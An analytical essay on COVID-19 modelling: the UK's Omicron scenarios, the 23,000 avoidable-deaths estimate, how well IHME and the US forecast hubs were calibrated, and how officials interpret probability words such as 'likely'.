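SPI-M-O published its statement on Saturday 18 December. That day Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator, described in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* how he had questioned Medley online about the modellers' choice of scenarios. Nelson had seen a JP Morgan analysis of an earlier LSHTM paper, which assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the previous variant. JP Morgan pointed to South African evidence that Omicron was milder, adjusted the assumption, and found that COVID-19 patients would occupy a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier. Nelson asked why the modellers had left out such a scenario.

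The two teams had treated severity differently. SPI-M-O's chairs explained in a statement on 19 December that LSHTM assumed Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta, while Warwick ran versions with 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of Delta's severity. According to the annex, the table of 15 December used Warwick's 20% and 50% versions. Nelson's complaint was therefore accurate about LSHTM but not about the Warwick runs behind the table that worried him.

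He could hardly have known this from SPI-M-O's statement, which listed severity as an uncertain assumption but did not give the values. The chairs' explanation came out on 23 December, after the Cabinet met.

"As severe as Delta" was easy to misunderstand. LSHTM assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta in people with no immunity. But Omicron infected many people who had been vaccinated or had caught an earlier variant, and they were less likely to need hospital treatment, so the average infection in LSHTM's model was milder than with Delta. Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Omicron scenarios*, acknowledged "substantial confusion" on this point and added runs in which Omicron had 70% of Delta's severity. Warwick's percentages were also easy to misread. Its 50% version could mean that the virus was half as severe, that boosters gave better protection against severe disease (92.5%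 instead of 85%), or some combination of the two. Even at 50%, about the same share of infections led to hospital admission as with Delta that summer and autumn, because Omicron could infect many older people whom vaccines had protected from Delta.

The South African results could not simply be applied to the UK, because patients in South Africa were younger and many had already had COVID-19. One scientist in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new SPI-M-O consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) called the reports "not directly transferable" to the UK. By 22 December there were early estimates from Scotland and England too, but SPI-M-O still thought it extremely difficult to produce precise estimates, partly because few older people had yet been admitted to hospital with Omicron.

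The government's slides contained another argument for acting before severity was known. If Omicron sent half as large a share of infected people to hospital as Delta did, admissions would reach any given level after one more doubling, about two days later. Even at a tenth of Delta's severity, the delay would be only about a week. This reasoning holds while infections are still doubling, but every epidemic stops growing at some point. For the same number of infections, halving the severity halves the peak in admissions. The argument therefore shows that a milder virus would delay admissions only briefly, but not whether the peak would be unmanageable, which was Nelson's question.

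Warwick's modellers calculated that even if Omicron were only 20% as severe as Delta, and Plan B were highly effective, hospital admissions would peak at between 3,000 and 9,000 a day. The actual peak was lower, so the assumed severity can't have been the only problem.

Medley told the committee that a critical issue was the generation time, the interval between one infection and the next. The modellers had assumed it was the same as Delta's, but it turned out to be shorter. Suppose infections grow at 0.4 per day. If each generation takes five days, each case must infect about 7.4 others (exp(0.4 × 5)) to produce that growth. If it takes three days, each case need infect only 3.3. In the simplest model, without any prior immunity, the first epidemic keeps growing until 86% of people have caught the disease and the second until 70%, even though both grow at the same rate early on.

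### Why attach no probabilities?

Bell asked Medley whether SPI-M-O estimated how likely its worst case was. Bell said a government can't guard against something with a one in 10,000 chance, but it can if the chance is one in 20. Medley replied that SPI-M-O deliberately gave no such figure because it was uncertain about the biology, government policy and how the public would react. It might have pooled expert judgements on the biology if there had been time. Medley also feared that if modellers named a favourite scenario, decision-makers would focus on it and forget the rest.

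He compared the scenarios to the illustrations for a savings plan, in which the company shows what the customer would receive at several interest rates but isn't allowed to say which rate to expect. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a saver can form a view of interest rates from public information, whereas a minister with no scientific training has almost no independent way to judge a new variant's generation time.

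Clark similarly objected that ministers had to decide, so somebody had to guess, and an uneducated guess was surely worse than an educated one. Medley said the modellers' guesses might be 10% more accurate than other people's but would still be guesses. When Clark suggested that modellers must have some advantage over lay people, Medley answered, "Quite possibly, but we have not tested that."

He had some evidence for his caution. One September, SPI-M-O had indicated which outcome it expected and had been wrong. Camilla Holten-Møller, who chaired Denmark's expert modelling group, said her group had once named a central scenario, also in September, and the real peak was higher. Both groups became reluctant to do it again. But these failures show only that a single favoured scenario can be wrong, not what would have happened if the groups had spread their probabilities over several scenarios.

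Modellers can estimate the chance of 3,000 admissions a day under Plan B without knowing how likely ministers are to keep it, so uncertainty about policy is also a weaker reason for not giving probabilities than it sounds. SPI-M-O had already made a similar judgement when it said that a very large peak of infections was almost certain under Plan B. The main difficulty is uncertainty about the biology and the public's behaviour, which was severe in mid-December.

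Without official probabilities, at least one minister looked for them elsewhere. Raghib Ali, a clinical epidemiologist at Cambridge, told the committee that Nadhim Zahawi, the Education Secretary, had asked for his best estimate before the Cabinet met. Ali advised that the most likely outcome was the best case or something better, based on how people had behaved in earlier waves and what he had heard from doctors in South Africa. He also recommended waiting a few more days before deciding. His forecast was right, and he had published it at the time. But one correct forecast is weak evidence of reliable judgement, and an adviser who had told another minister the opposite might not have been invited to the hearing. Bell thought it strange that such a challenge reached the Cabinet through a single minister.

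### "We model what we are asked to model"

Medley told Nelson that "we generally model what we are asked to model", and that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson concluded that the modellers had a very limited brief to produce worst cases, and that ministers might never see an equally plausible scenario in which no lockdown was necessary. Robert Dingwall, a former member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, said the remarks revealed "a fundamental problem of scientific ethics in Sage" and criticised the unquestioning response to the brief.

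Medley told the committee that Dingwall's criticism was unfair. He said the modellers were unpaid volunteers who could model whatever they liked, and that it would be pointless to model something no decision-maker cared about. Hallett's Inquiry report supports him on one point. It records that much of SPI-M-O's research was not commissioned and that members often brought their own analyses. But it also describes pressure from the government. Vallance complained that the government often asked questions too detailed for the available evidence, and SPI-M-O became "overwhelmed" by requests for very specific scenarios.

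Still, Nelson was right that a scenario in which the government needn't act is relevant to the decision, because its likelihood helps determine whether acting is worthwhile. If ministers see only the cases that call for restrictions, they can choose among restrictions but can't sensibly decide whether to have any. Medley's colleagues replied that they had communicated best cases as well as worst cases, and some groups had modelled a milder Omicron. But the table's best case under Plan B was a peak of 3,000 admissions a day.

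Medley said the worst thing for him as chair would be for the government to ask, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" Clark observed that the reverse question, why nobody had said it could be so mild, seemed to matter less. If advisers are blamed more for underestimating a disaster than for overestimating one, that is enough to push scenarios upwards, even if no one prefers lockdowns.

The press then selected again, putting the figure of 6,000 deaths on its front pages, according to Ali. He said that by 20 December enough new information had arrived to rule out the worst cases, and that he would have narrowed the range to between 200 and 1,000. Medley thought nobody had the job of explaining the models to the public. He had talked to journalists throughout the pandemic, but people didn't see him as an independent commentator because he was also advising the government.

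### How Denmark treated behaviour

In their models, LSHTM and Warwick estimated recent behaviour from the data and assumed it would continue, apart from the effects of new restrictions and the school holidays. Neither tried to predict how people would change their behaviour as cases rose. SPI-M-O warned that voluntary changes could make "a big difference in either direction". Some of this change was already visible in the government's slides, which showed journeys on the London Underground down 26% in a week on 16 December and footfall in city centres down 25% on 13 December.

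The Danish modellers had included voluntary caution since early autumn. They worked with the HOPE project at Aarhus, which surveyed behaviour every week, and they reduced transmission in the model when case numbers rose. Holten-Møller's first Omicron models, on 17 December, otherwise took much the same approach as the British ones. One scenario assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, and the other that it was half as severe. By 6 January, the half-severity scenario matched Danish admissions better.

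MPs wanted to know why Denmark had done better, and Bell listed the neglect of human behaviour among the British modellers' failures. Holten-Møller said the question was difficult to answer, but suggested that her group had perhaps used more detailed information, including the effect of behaviour. Denmark had also introduced new closures on 17 December, which the model included, and gave 3.5 million booster doses before the end of the year. A new subvariant then added a peak that the model had missed. Given these other factors, the comparison can't isolate the effect of modelling behaviour.

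Medley thought he might have been wrong to leave out the Danish rule. He had left it out because British behaviour had been hard to anticipate. In July 2021, when the COVID-19 app told huge numbers of people to isolate, transmission fell faster than in any lockdown, yet mobile-phone data on people's movements hardly showed it. People respond to their sense of danger, and Holten-Møller doubted that the same number of cases would frighten Danes as much once they had experienced Omicron.

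Ali was more confident. He pointed out that the British outcome resembled the scenario for Step 1, as though the country had locked itself down, and the figures for admissions and deaths do fit that column of the table. Medley agreed that behaviour had changed as much as it would in a lockdown. But a milder virus, a shorter generation time and rapid boosters would also reduce admissions and deaths, so we can't tell from the match alone how much was due to caution. Some of that caution may have been a response to the scenarios themselves, as Bell suggested.

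Assuming that people would keep behaving as they had recently was legitimate in a scenario, but it was a poor guess about what the British public would do in December 2021. Most readers had no way of telling whether they were looking at a scenario or a prediction.

### Twenty-three thousand deaths

The Covid Inquiry's report of November 2025 includes a scenario in which England locked down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it did. In that scenario, about 23,000 fewer people would have died there by 1 July, a reduction of 48%. The number matches a 2021 paper by Edward Knock, Lilith Whittles and colleagues, from the same Imperial College centre as Report 9. They estimated that an earlier lockdown could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600.

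To some extent the Inquiry did what others had done with the Omicron table, treating a model's output under an assumption as a fact about the world. But the two cases differed greatly. In December 2021 the modellers didn't know how severe the virus was, how quickly it passed from person to person or how the public would react. Knock and colleagues were studying a wave that had finished, so they could fit their model to the deaths, hospital admissions and antibody surveys, and the main thing they had to imagine was a different date.

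A rough calculation suggests that the estimated 48% reduction in deaths is reasonable. If a lockdown stops growth whenever it starts, starting a week earlier divides the size of the epidemic by the factor by which it would have grown that week. With the doubling time of 3.3 days that SPI-M-O used for worst-case planning, infections would have grown more than fourfold, so locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by over three-quarters. A 48% reduction implies that infections only roughly doubled, which is consistent with growth having slowed after 16 March, when the government began asking people to avoid unnecessary contact. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on everyone having behaved as normal until the lockdown.

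The estimate assumes that people would have obeyed an earlier lockdown as well as they obeyed the real one, even though fewer people would have died by then and the danger would have been less obvious. Knock and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths under the earlier lockdown, so even if the model was right, the reduction could have been anything from about 10,000 to 33,000.

The figure of 23,000 is also an estimate of deaths avoided by July, and the number avoided over the whole pandemic could be smaller. At a fatality rate of about 1%, 23,000 fewer deaths means about 2.3 million fewer people infected, or 4% of England's population. Those people would still have been susceptible in the autumn, and some of them might have caught the virus and died before the vaccines reached them.

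Later accounts dropped more of the conditions. The barristers' chambers Garden Court North reported in *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes and delayed lockdown* (2025) that the Inquiry had found that mistakes and delays "led to approximately 23,000 avoidable deaths". Civil Service World (2025) wrote that the failure to act more promptly "could have cost more than 20,000 lives", which is less precise and closer to what the modelling supports. An earlier lockdown would very probably have saved thousands of lives that spring, but the evidence for any exact number is much weaker.

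## How overconfident have forecasting models been?

Nobody can check the 95% interval that Knock and colleagues gave for an earlier lockdown, because that lockdown never happened. Forecasts of real events are easier to test. If a model gives a 95% interval for tomorrow's deaths in each of 50 American states, two or three outcomes should fall outside their intervals. If 25 do, the intervals are far too narrow. If the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the intervals are about a third as wide as they should be.

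Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. Low coverage on a single day is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the states aren't independent and one national surprise can push many outcomes outside their intervals at once. A forecaster can also get good coverage by giving very wide intervals, so evaluators use scores that penalise width as well. For a 95% interval, the usual score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, and lower is better.

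Suppose one model forecasts 100 to 200 deaths and another forecasts 50 to 250. Each forecast's score is the width of its range plus 40 points for every death above or below that range, and lower scores are better. If 150 people die, the forecasts score 100 and 200, so the narrower one does better. If 210 people die, the narrower one scores 500 (100 + 40 × 10) and the wider one still scores 200. The weighted interval score combines this calculation for several intervals with the error of the central estimate. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating their actual uncertainty.

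### The IHME model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, released its first COVID-19 model on 26 March 2020. Most other models simulated transmission, as the SIR model does, and projected millions of deaths unless someone acted. As *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* recounts, IHME's researchers thought such models could not account for the ways people and governments would respond. They left transmission out and fitted a curve to the deaths so far:

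D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here D(t) is the cumulative death rate on day t, p is its final level, β is the day when daily deaths peak, and α controls how fast the curve rises. The function erf is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve, which is a symmetrical bell curve proportional to exp(−α²(t − β)²). Deaths in the model must therefore fall as quickly as they rose and cannot rise again. A contemporary review, Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, noted that the method limited how well the model could capture slow declines and resurgences.

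IHME also had little data. Only 27 states had enough deaths to be included in the fit, and Wuhan was the only place where the wave had ended, so the estimated effect of social distancing came largely from one Chinese city. IHME assumed that every state would adopt strict distancing within a week and keep it in place.

The IHME model first estimated 81,114 American COVID-19 deaths over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) opened with the model's unrounded figures, including 2,271 deaths on 15 April and a shortage of 61,509 hospital beds. Officials discussed the model at White House briefings, and *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* cites reports that it influenced strategy there. In Hawaii, officials with few epidemiologists to consult used it when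 deciding whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into wards. Because Hawaii had fewer than five deaths, IHME estimated its hospital demand using a ratio from the seven places in the country with the most cases, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*.

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's forecasts of the next day's deaths with the deaths each state reported. The table gives the percentage of states in each position on selected days.

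| Day forecast | Inside the 95% interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27 | 47 | 26 |
| 31 March | 33 | 16 | 51 |
| 1 April | 24 | 37 | 39 |
| 2 April | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| 4 April | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| 13 April | 84 | 14 | 2 |
| 17 April | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 April | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 May | 45 | 47 | 8 |

In the first four days, outcomes in between 51% and 76% of states fell outside the forecast intervals. The forecasts were mostly too high on 30 March and mostly too low the next day, so a consistent bias can't explain the failure. More recent data didn't make the intervals more reliable. Those issued three days before 1 April contained 43% of that day's outcomes, while those issued the day before contained 24%.

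Coverage improved in April because IHME had made the intervals much wider. Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates had not become more accurate. When IHME revised the model in early May, the intervals narrowed again and coverage fell sharply.

IHME's partial defence was that it was interested in the general trend with the May version. An interval for the trend can be accurate and still miss many daily counts, because states report fewer deaths at weekends and sometimes report backlogs all at once. Marchant and colleagues replied that someone allocating ventilators needs to know the risk in a particular place, not the risk around an average smoothed over as many as 20 days. I think they are right about what the user needs, although uneven reporting does make next-day deaths an unusually harsh test.

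Models other than IHME's had this problem too. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) tested several models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State. The prediction intervals from IHME's model and one other missed their intended coverage at every forecast horizon. A University of Texas model got worse the further ahead it forecast, and it tended to predict too few deaths.

In April, IHME's longer-range forecast was for around 60,000 US deaths in the first wave. The country passed that number before the end of the month and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics who accused IHME of understating the epidemic mistook a projection conditional on continued distancing for a forecast of what would happen.

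This is a reasonable defence of the summer totals, because many states reopened in May. But it doesn't explain the April deaths, since most people who died then had caught the virus while restrictions were in force. Nor can it explain why the next-day intervals failed. The original interval for the four-month total only just included the reported deaths, which reached about 150,000 by the end of July, but officials who had planned for 81,114 deaths would have been badly surprised.

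IHME replaced its method twice that spring. On 4 May it added a component that simulated transmission. Think Global Health's *Uncertainty and the COVID-19 Pandemic* attributes a large jump in IHME's estimate of deaths to this change. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a third version, from late May, that replaced the original bell-shaped curve with flexible curves called splines. In October IHME's researchers published *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, a title that no longer suggested a forecast.

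### The Forecast Hub

One model's failures in its first weeks are a poor guide to forecasting in general. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted forecasts in a standard format before the outcomes were known, so they couldn't later leave out the ones that proved wrong. By May 2022 the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week it combined the latest forecasts into a single ensemble forecast.

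Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the 28 models that had submitted enough forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Two of them were deliberately naive. The hub's baseline simply predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with an interval based on how much deaths had changed from week to week in the past. These are some of the results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead:

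| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Error relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Hub baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| IHME's later model | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

None of the 28 reached 95%, and half of them covered less than 80%. But an overconfident model can still be more accurate than a well-calibrated one. IHME's later model was very overconfident, yet its weighted interval score was 21% better than the baseline's. The baseline was much better calibrated because it forecast no change and put wide intervals around that forecast. IHME's model would have been more useful to officials who needed a best guess, but the baseline would have been safer for judging how bad things could get. The ensemble was better than either for both purposes.

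Errors in the death forecasts were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Most teams widened their intervals enough to compensate, so coverage changed little. Coverage fell more in influenza forecasts. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that a similar ensemble's 95% intervals for hospital admissions covered 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, then 86% and 78% in the second.

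Averages over many weeks also don't show when the misses happen. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths contained less than 80% of outcomes. Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

Case forecasts failed more seriously. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes even one week ahead as the winter wave of 2020 began, and again as Delta and Omicron spread. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, actual cases fell outside the interval in most places at every forecast horizon.

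Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases give a few weeks' warning of deaths. Cases have no similarly reliable early signal, so many models extended the recent trend, and forecasts of an increase were most common just as cases were peaking. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states. One team had coverage of at least 90% at every geographical scale, but it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before Delta spread widely, so we don't know whether its coverage would have stayed that high.

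This record is discouraging because governments most need a forecast when an epidemic is about to change direction. But Cramer and colleagues point out that judging models only on turning points would reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic changes, because the test would leave out its false alarms.

People who forecast without a formal model also seem to be overconfident. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the 90% intervals from a combination of human forecasts covered 69% of outcomes for cases, the same share as those from an ensemble of models. The human forecasters and the models all overshot the peak in July 2021.

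### Scoring scenarios that did not come true

A second American project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, produced projections for months ahead. In each round, organisers asked several teams to model the same four scenarios. These usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible new variant. A projection could turn out wrong because the model was flawed or because reality didn't match the scenario.

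Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate these possibilities. They discarded every week after a variant the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what happened with vaccination and the virus, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose. This left about 31% of the original material, which they called "plausible scenario-weeks".

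Unanticipated variants made half of the 14 published rounds of projections out of date, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. Omicron arrived so quickly that the organisers cancelled another round before releasing it.

The models were still overconfident after Howerton and colleagues had removed the worst of the false assumptions, so false assumptions were probably not the main problem. The typical model's 95% intervals contained only 40% to 42% of outcomes, depending on whether it was projecting cases, hospital admissions or deaths. The ensemble's contained 78% to 80%. In the Delta rounds, the scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility, but the projections still missed the size and timing of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer.

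The best projections were for the first Omicron wave. The organisers used early data from South Africa to design the scenarios, and the projections closely matched the next three months, whereas British modellers had been far too pessimistic about the same variant. Across all rounds, though, the ensemble's central projection identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing.

Under this scoring method, the evaluators chose the closest scenario after seeing what happened, which gave the modellers several chances to be right. A good score also doesn't guarantee good assumptions. The scenarios judged most realistic had the best scores in only 57% of comparisons, so some projections must have scored well despite less realistic assumptions.

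The ensemble did much better than its members partly because of how the organisers combined them. Suppose one model's interval is 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another's is 5,000 to 6,000. Averaging the ends gives 3,000 to 4,000, a range to which both models assign a very low probability. The Scenario Modeling Hub instead averaged the probabilities, after trimming the extremes. Without trimming, that would give an interval from about 1,000 to 6,000, which reflects the models' disagreement.

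### Why are the intervals too narrow?

*Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) explains that a crude model can look more certain than a sophisticated one because intervals usually leave out structural uncertainty. A rigid model can produce only a few shapes of curve and has few parameters, so a small amount of data can estimate them precisely. A more flexible model with the same data will usually have wider intervals. IHME's original model was very rigid. It assumed that the epidemic would follow a bell curve, and its intervals showed only how precisely the data determined that curve.

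Thorén and Gerlee say that modellers "domesticate" uncertainty. They start with far more uncertainty than anyone could calculate with and keep the parts their model can represent. A modeller might leave something out because it belongs to another discipline, because nobody knows how to include it, or because including it would make the results too unstable to be useful. For example, everyone knew the virus would evolve, but modellers making short-term predictions usually left out new variants because there were too many possibilities and chance played too large a part.

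Including too much in a model can be worse than leaving things out. In April 2020 two Swedish researchers published a detailed simulation that drew on eight fields, from demography to hospital logistics. They projected 90,000 deaths in Sweden by 1 June if the existing measures continued. The measures continued without major changes, and Thorén and Gerlee put the actual number at about 6,000. Thorén and Gerlee argue that no single group could make reliable assumptions in so many fields, and that each poorly understood process added more uncertainty. They want modellers to choose simplifications that suit the decision, which may require working with officials while building the model.

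The Forecast Hub's organisers had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy, behaviour and the virus, but most teams submitted forecasts that depended on particular assumptions about these changes. Only seven of the 28 models of deaths explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The rest were closer to projections, and their intervals left out much of what could go wrong.

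Combining models can't remove an error they all share. If n models have errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 28 independent models would reduce the error by 81%. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, averaging reduces the error by only 28%, and adding a thousand more models would hardly help.

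In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), the statisticians Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith describe the underlying mistake as confusing the model with the world. A model's probabilities are correct inside "model-land", where its assumptions are true by definition, but decision-makers have to act in the real world. Thompson and Smith offer two ways out of model-land. Forecasters who face similar problems repeatedly, as with tomorrow's weather, can compare past forecasts with the outcomes and correct new ones. When they are extrapolating to conditions nobody has seen, they need expert judgement to say how far to trust the model.

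In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range that contained 90% of its models' projections of warming and judged that actual warming, under the same emissions, had at least a 66% chance of falling inside it, rather than a 90% chance. Such an adjustment is subjective, but so is the choice of a model, and readers can at least see the adjustment. However, the British experiment with human forecasters suggests that expert judgement may be overconfident too.

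Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, puts more emphasis on incentives. He calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. Under his "law of decreasing credibility," stronger assumptions produce stronger but less credible conclusions. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate depended on how millions of people and companies would respond to a complicated law, but the headline figure came without a range because congressional budgeting uses single numbers.

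Manski argues that researchers get more attention for strong findings, and that officials and the public reward simple analyses with a clear recommendation. Analysts may also believe that policymakers can't cope with uncertainty. Manski repeats a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range of forecasts and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle.

Incentives probably explain a lot about why caveats disappear in public, but they are less convincing as a full explanation of the Forecast Hub's results. The hub required teams to submit intervals and scored them in a way that rewarded honesty about uncertainty, yet most teams were still overconfident. I suspect that many of these modellers sincerely reported the uncertainty their models captured and had no good way to estimate the rest.

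### Did the early models exaggerate the first wave?

Thorén and Gerlee write that the early Imperial College and IHME models wildly exaggerated outcomes such as deaths and hospitalisations. This is at best half right for IHME, whose projections of hospital demand came down in later updates but whose death totals were too low.

Critics have a more serious argument against the models that simulated transmission. These models generally treated everyone in an age group as equally susceptible and well connected, and they projected that an unchecked first wave would infect more than 80% of the population. The actual first wave infected no more than about 10% in most European countries, whether restrictions were strict or loose. The critics propose that people vary greatly in these respects, so the virus infects the most susceptible and sociable first and then spreads less easily.

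The size of this effect depends on an assumption about how susceptibility varies between people, which was very hard to check in March 2020. In the simple SIR model with an R of 2.5, an epidemic starts to shrink once 60% of people have been infected. If susceptibility instead follows a gamma distribution, each case infects R × s^(1 + v) others, where s is the share of the population still uninfected and v is the variance of susceptibility divided by the square of its mean. When the standard deviation is twice the mean, v is 4 and the epidemic starts to shrink once only 17% have been infected. An uncertainty interval for R would not have captured this possibility, because it comes from the structure of the model.

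Defenders reply that the first wave was small because people changed their behaviour, whereas Imperial's estimate of half a million deaths assumed they wouldn't. People also stayed at home in countries with loose restrictions, so this explains the similarity between countries as well as the critics' account does. Later events favour the defenders, because Sweden had a large second wave in the autumn of 2020, before the more transmissible Alpha variant was common there. If immunity among the most exposed people had been enough to end the first wave, it should have done more to prevent the second. People do vary, so simple models probably exaggerated the size of an unchecked epidemic somewhat, but variation can't have been the main reason the first wave stopped at 10%.

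The reply works less well for models presented as projections of the actual policy. The Swedish simulation assumed roughly the measures that Sweden kept, and included assumptions about how people would comply and react to reported deaths. If its projection was 15 times too high because Swedes were more cautious than the modelers assumed, then the modelers misjudged behavior they had set out to model.

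## How do officials read probabilities and ranges?

A well-calibrated forecast can still mislead readers who take its words to mean different odds than its writers intended. When SPI-M-O told ministers in December 2021 that an outcome was "highly likely", it defined the phrase as 80% to 90%, but a definition helps only readers who notice and use it. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people interpret such phrases, mostly with students or members of the public. Evidence about officials is scarcer, and some of the earliest comes from American intelligence.

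### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies told policymakers to consider a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board whose members had all approved the wording, had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

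Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin of several points. The margins left a gap between 12% and 20%, so the table had no phrase for a one-in-seven chance. Kent also reminded readers to consider the odds of the opposite outcome. An estimate that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane still meant there was about a one-in-four chance that he would.

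The agencies never adopted the table. Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at it, and others thought it gave language a bogus precision. Senior people could also change the wording at the last minute, and Kent suggests that no one would have told the director of the CIA that his handwritten revision wasn't allowed.

In the mid-1960s, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts chose a probability for each of 41 expressions, while the policy officers answered a simplified questionnaire that left out many of the expressions. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one.

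| Phrase | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |

Wark concluded that policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts. But for the expressions that both groups rated, their most common answers never differed by more than ten points, and many were the same. For "serious possibility", the policy officers' most common answer was higher than the analysts', the opposite of what had happened in 1951. Kent's story is good evidence that the phrase was ambiguous, but not that policymakers generally took it to mean low odds.

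These results suggest that "probably" can give a briefing's readers a rough idea of the odds, while "possibly" conveys hardly anything about them. But "probably" still covers a wide range, so a minister who would open a field hospital at an 80% chance of overcrowding but not at 60% couldn't decide from that word alone.

### Numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, adopted a fixed scale for terms such as "very likely" (a probability above 90%) and "likely" (above 66%). Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood it. Their participants were 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students.

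The volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had intended. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a numerical range beside each probability phrase, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one within it. The table below compares the median estimates of those who saw only words in the text, with or without access to the definitions, and those who also saw numbers.

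| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median with words alone | Median with numbers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

With words alone, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, the same as "unlikely". Adding numbers lowered the estimate to 17%, still above the upper limit shown on the screen. Across all the phrases, adding numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

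A separate table of definitions was less useful. Budescu and colleagues also asked readers for the lowest and highest probabilities each phrase could mean. For the four main phrases, only 6% of these ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's when readers had no definitions, and 14% did when readers could look them up.

Three of the sentences were confusing because they combined "unlikely" or "very unlikely" with a "not", including one on whether heatwaves would *not* become more frequent. A reader could easily lose track of which outcome the probability described. But sentences with the same probability phrase produced broadly similar answers, so the double negatives can't have been the whole problem.

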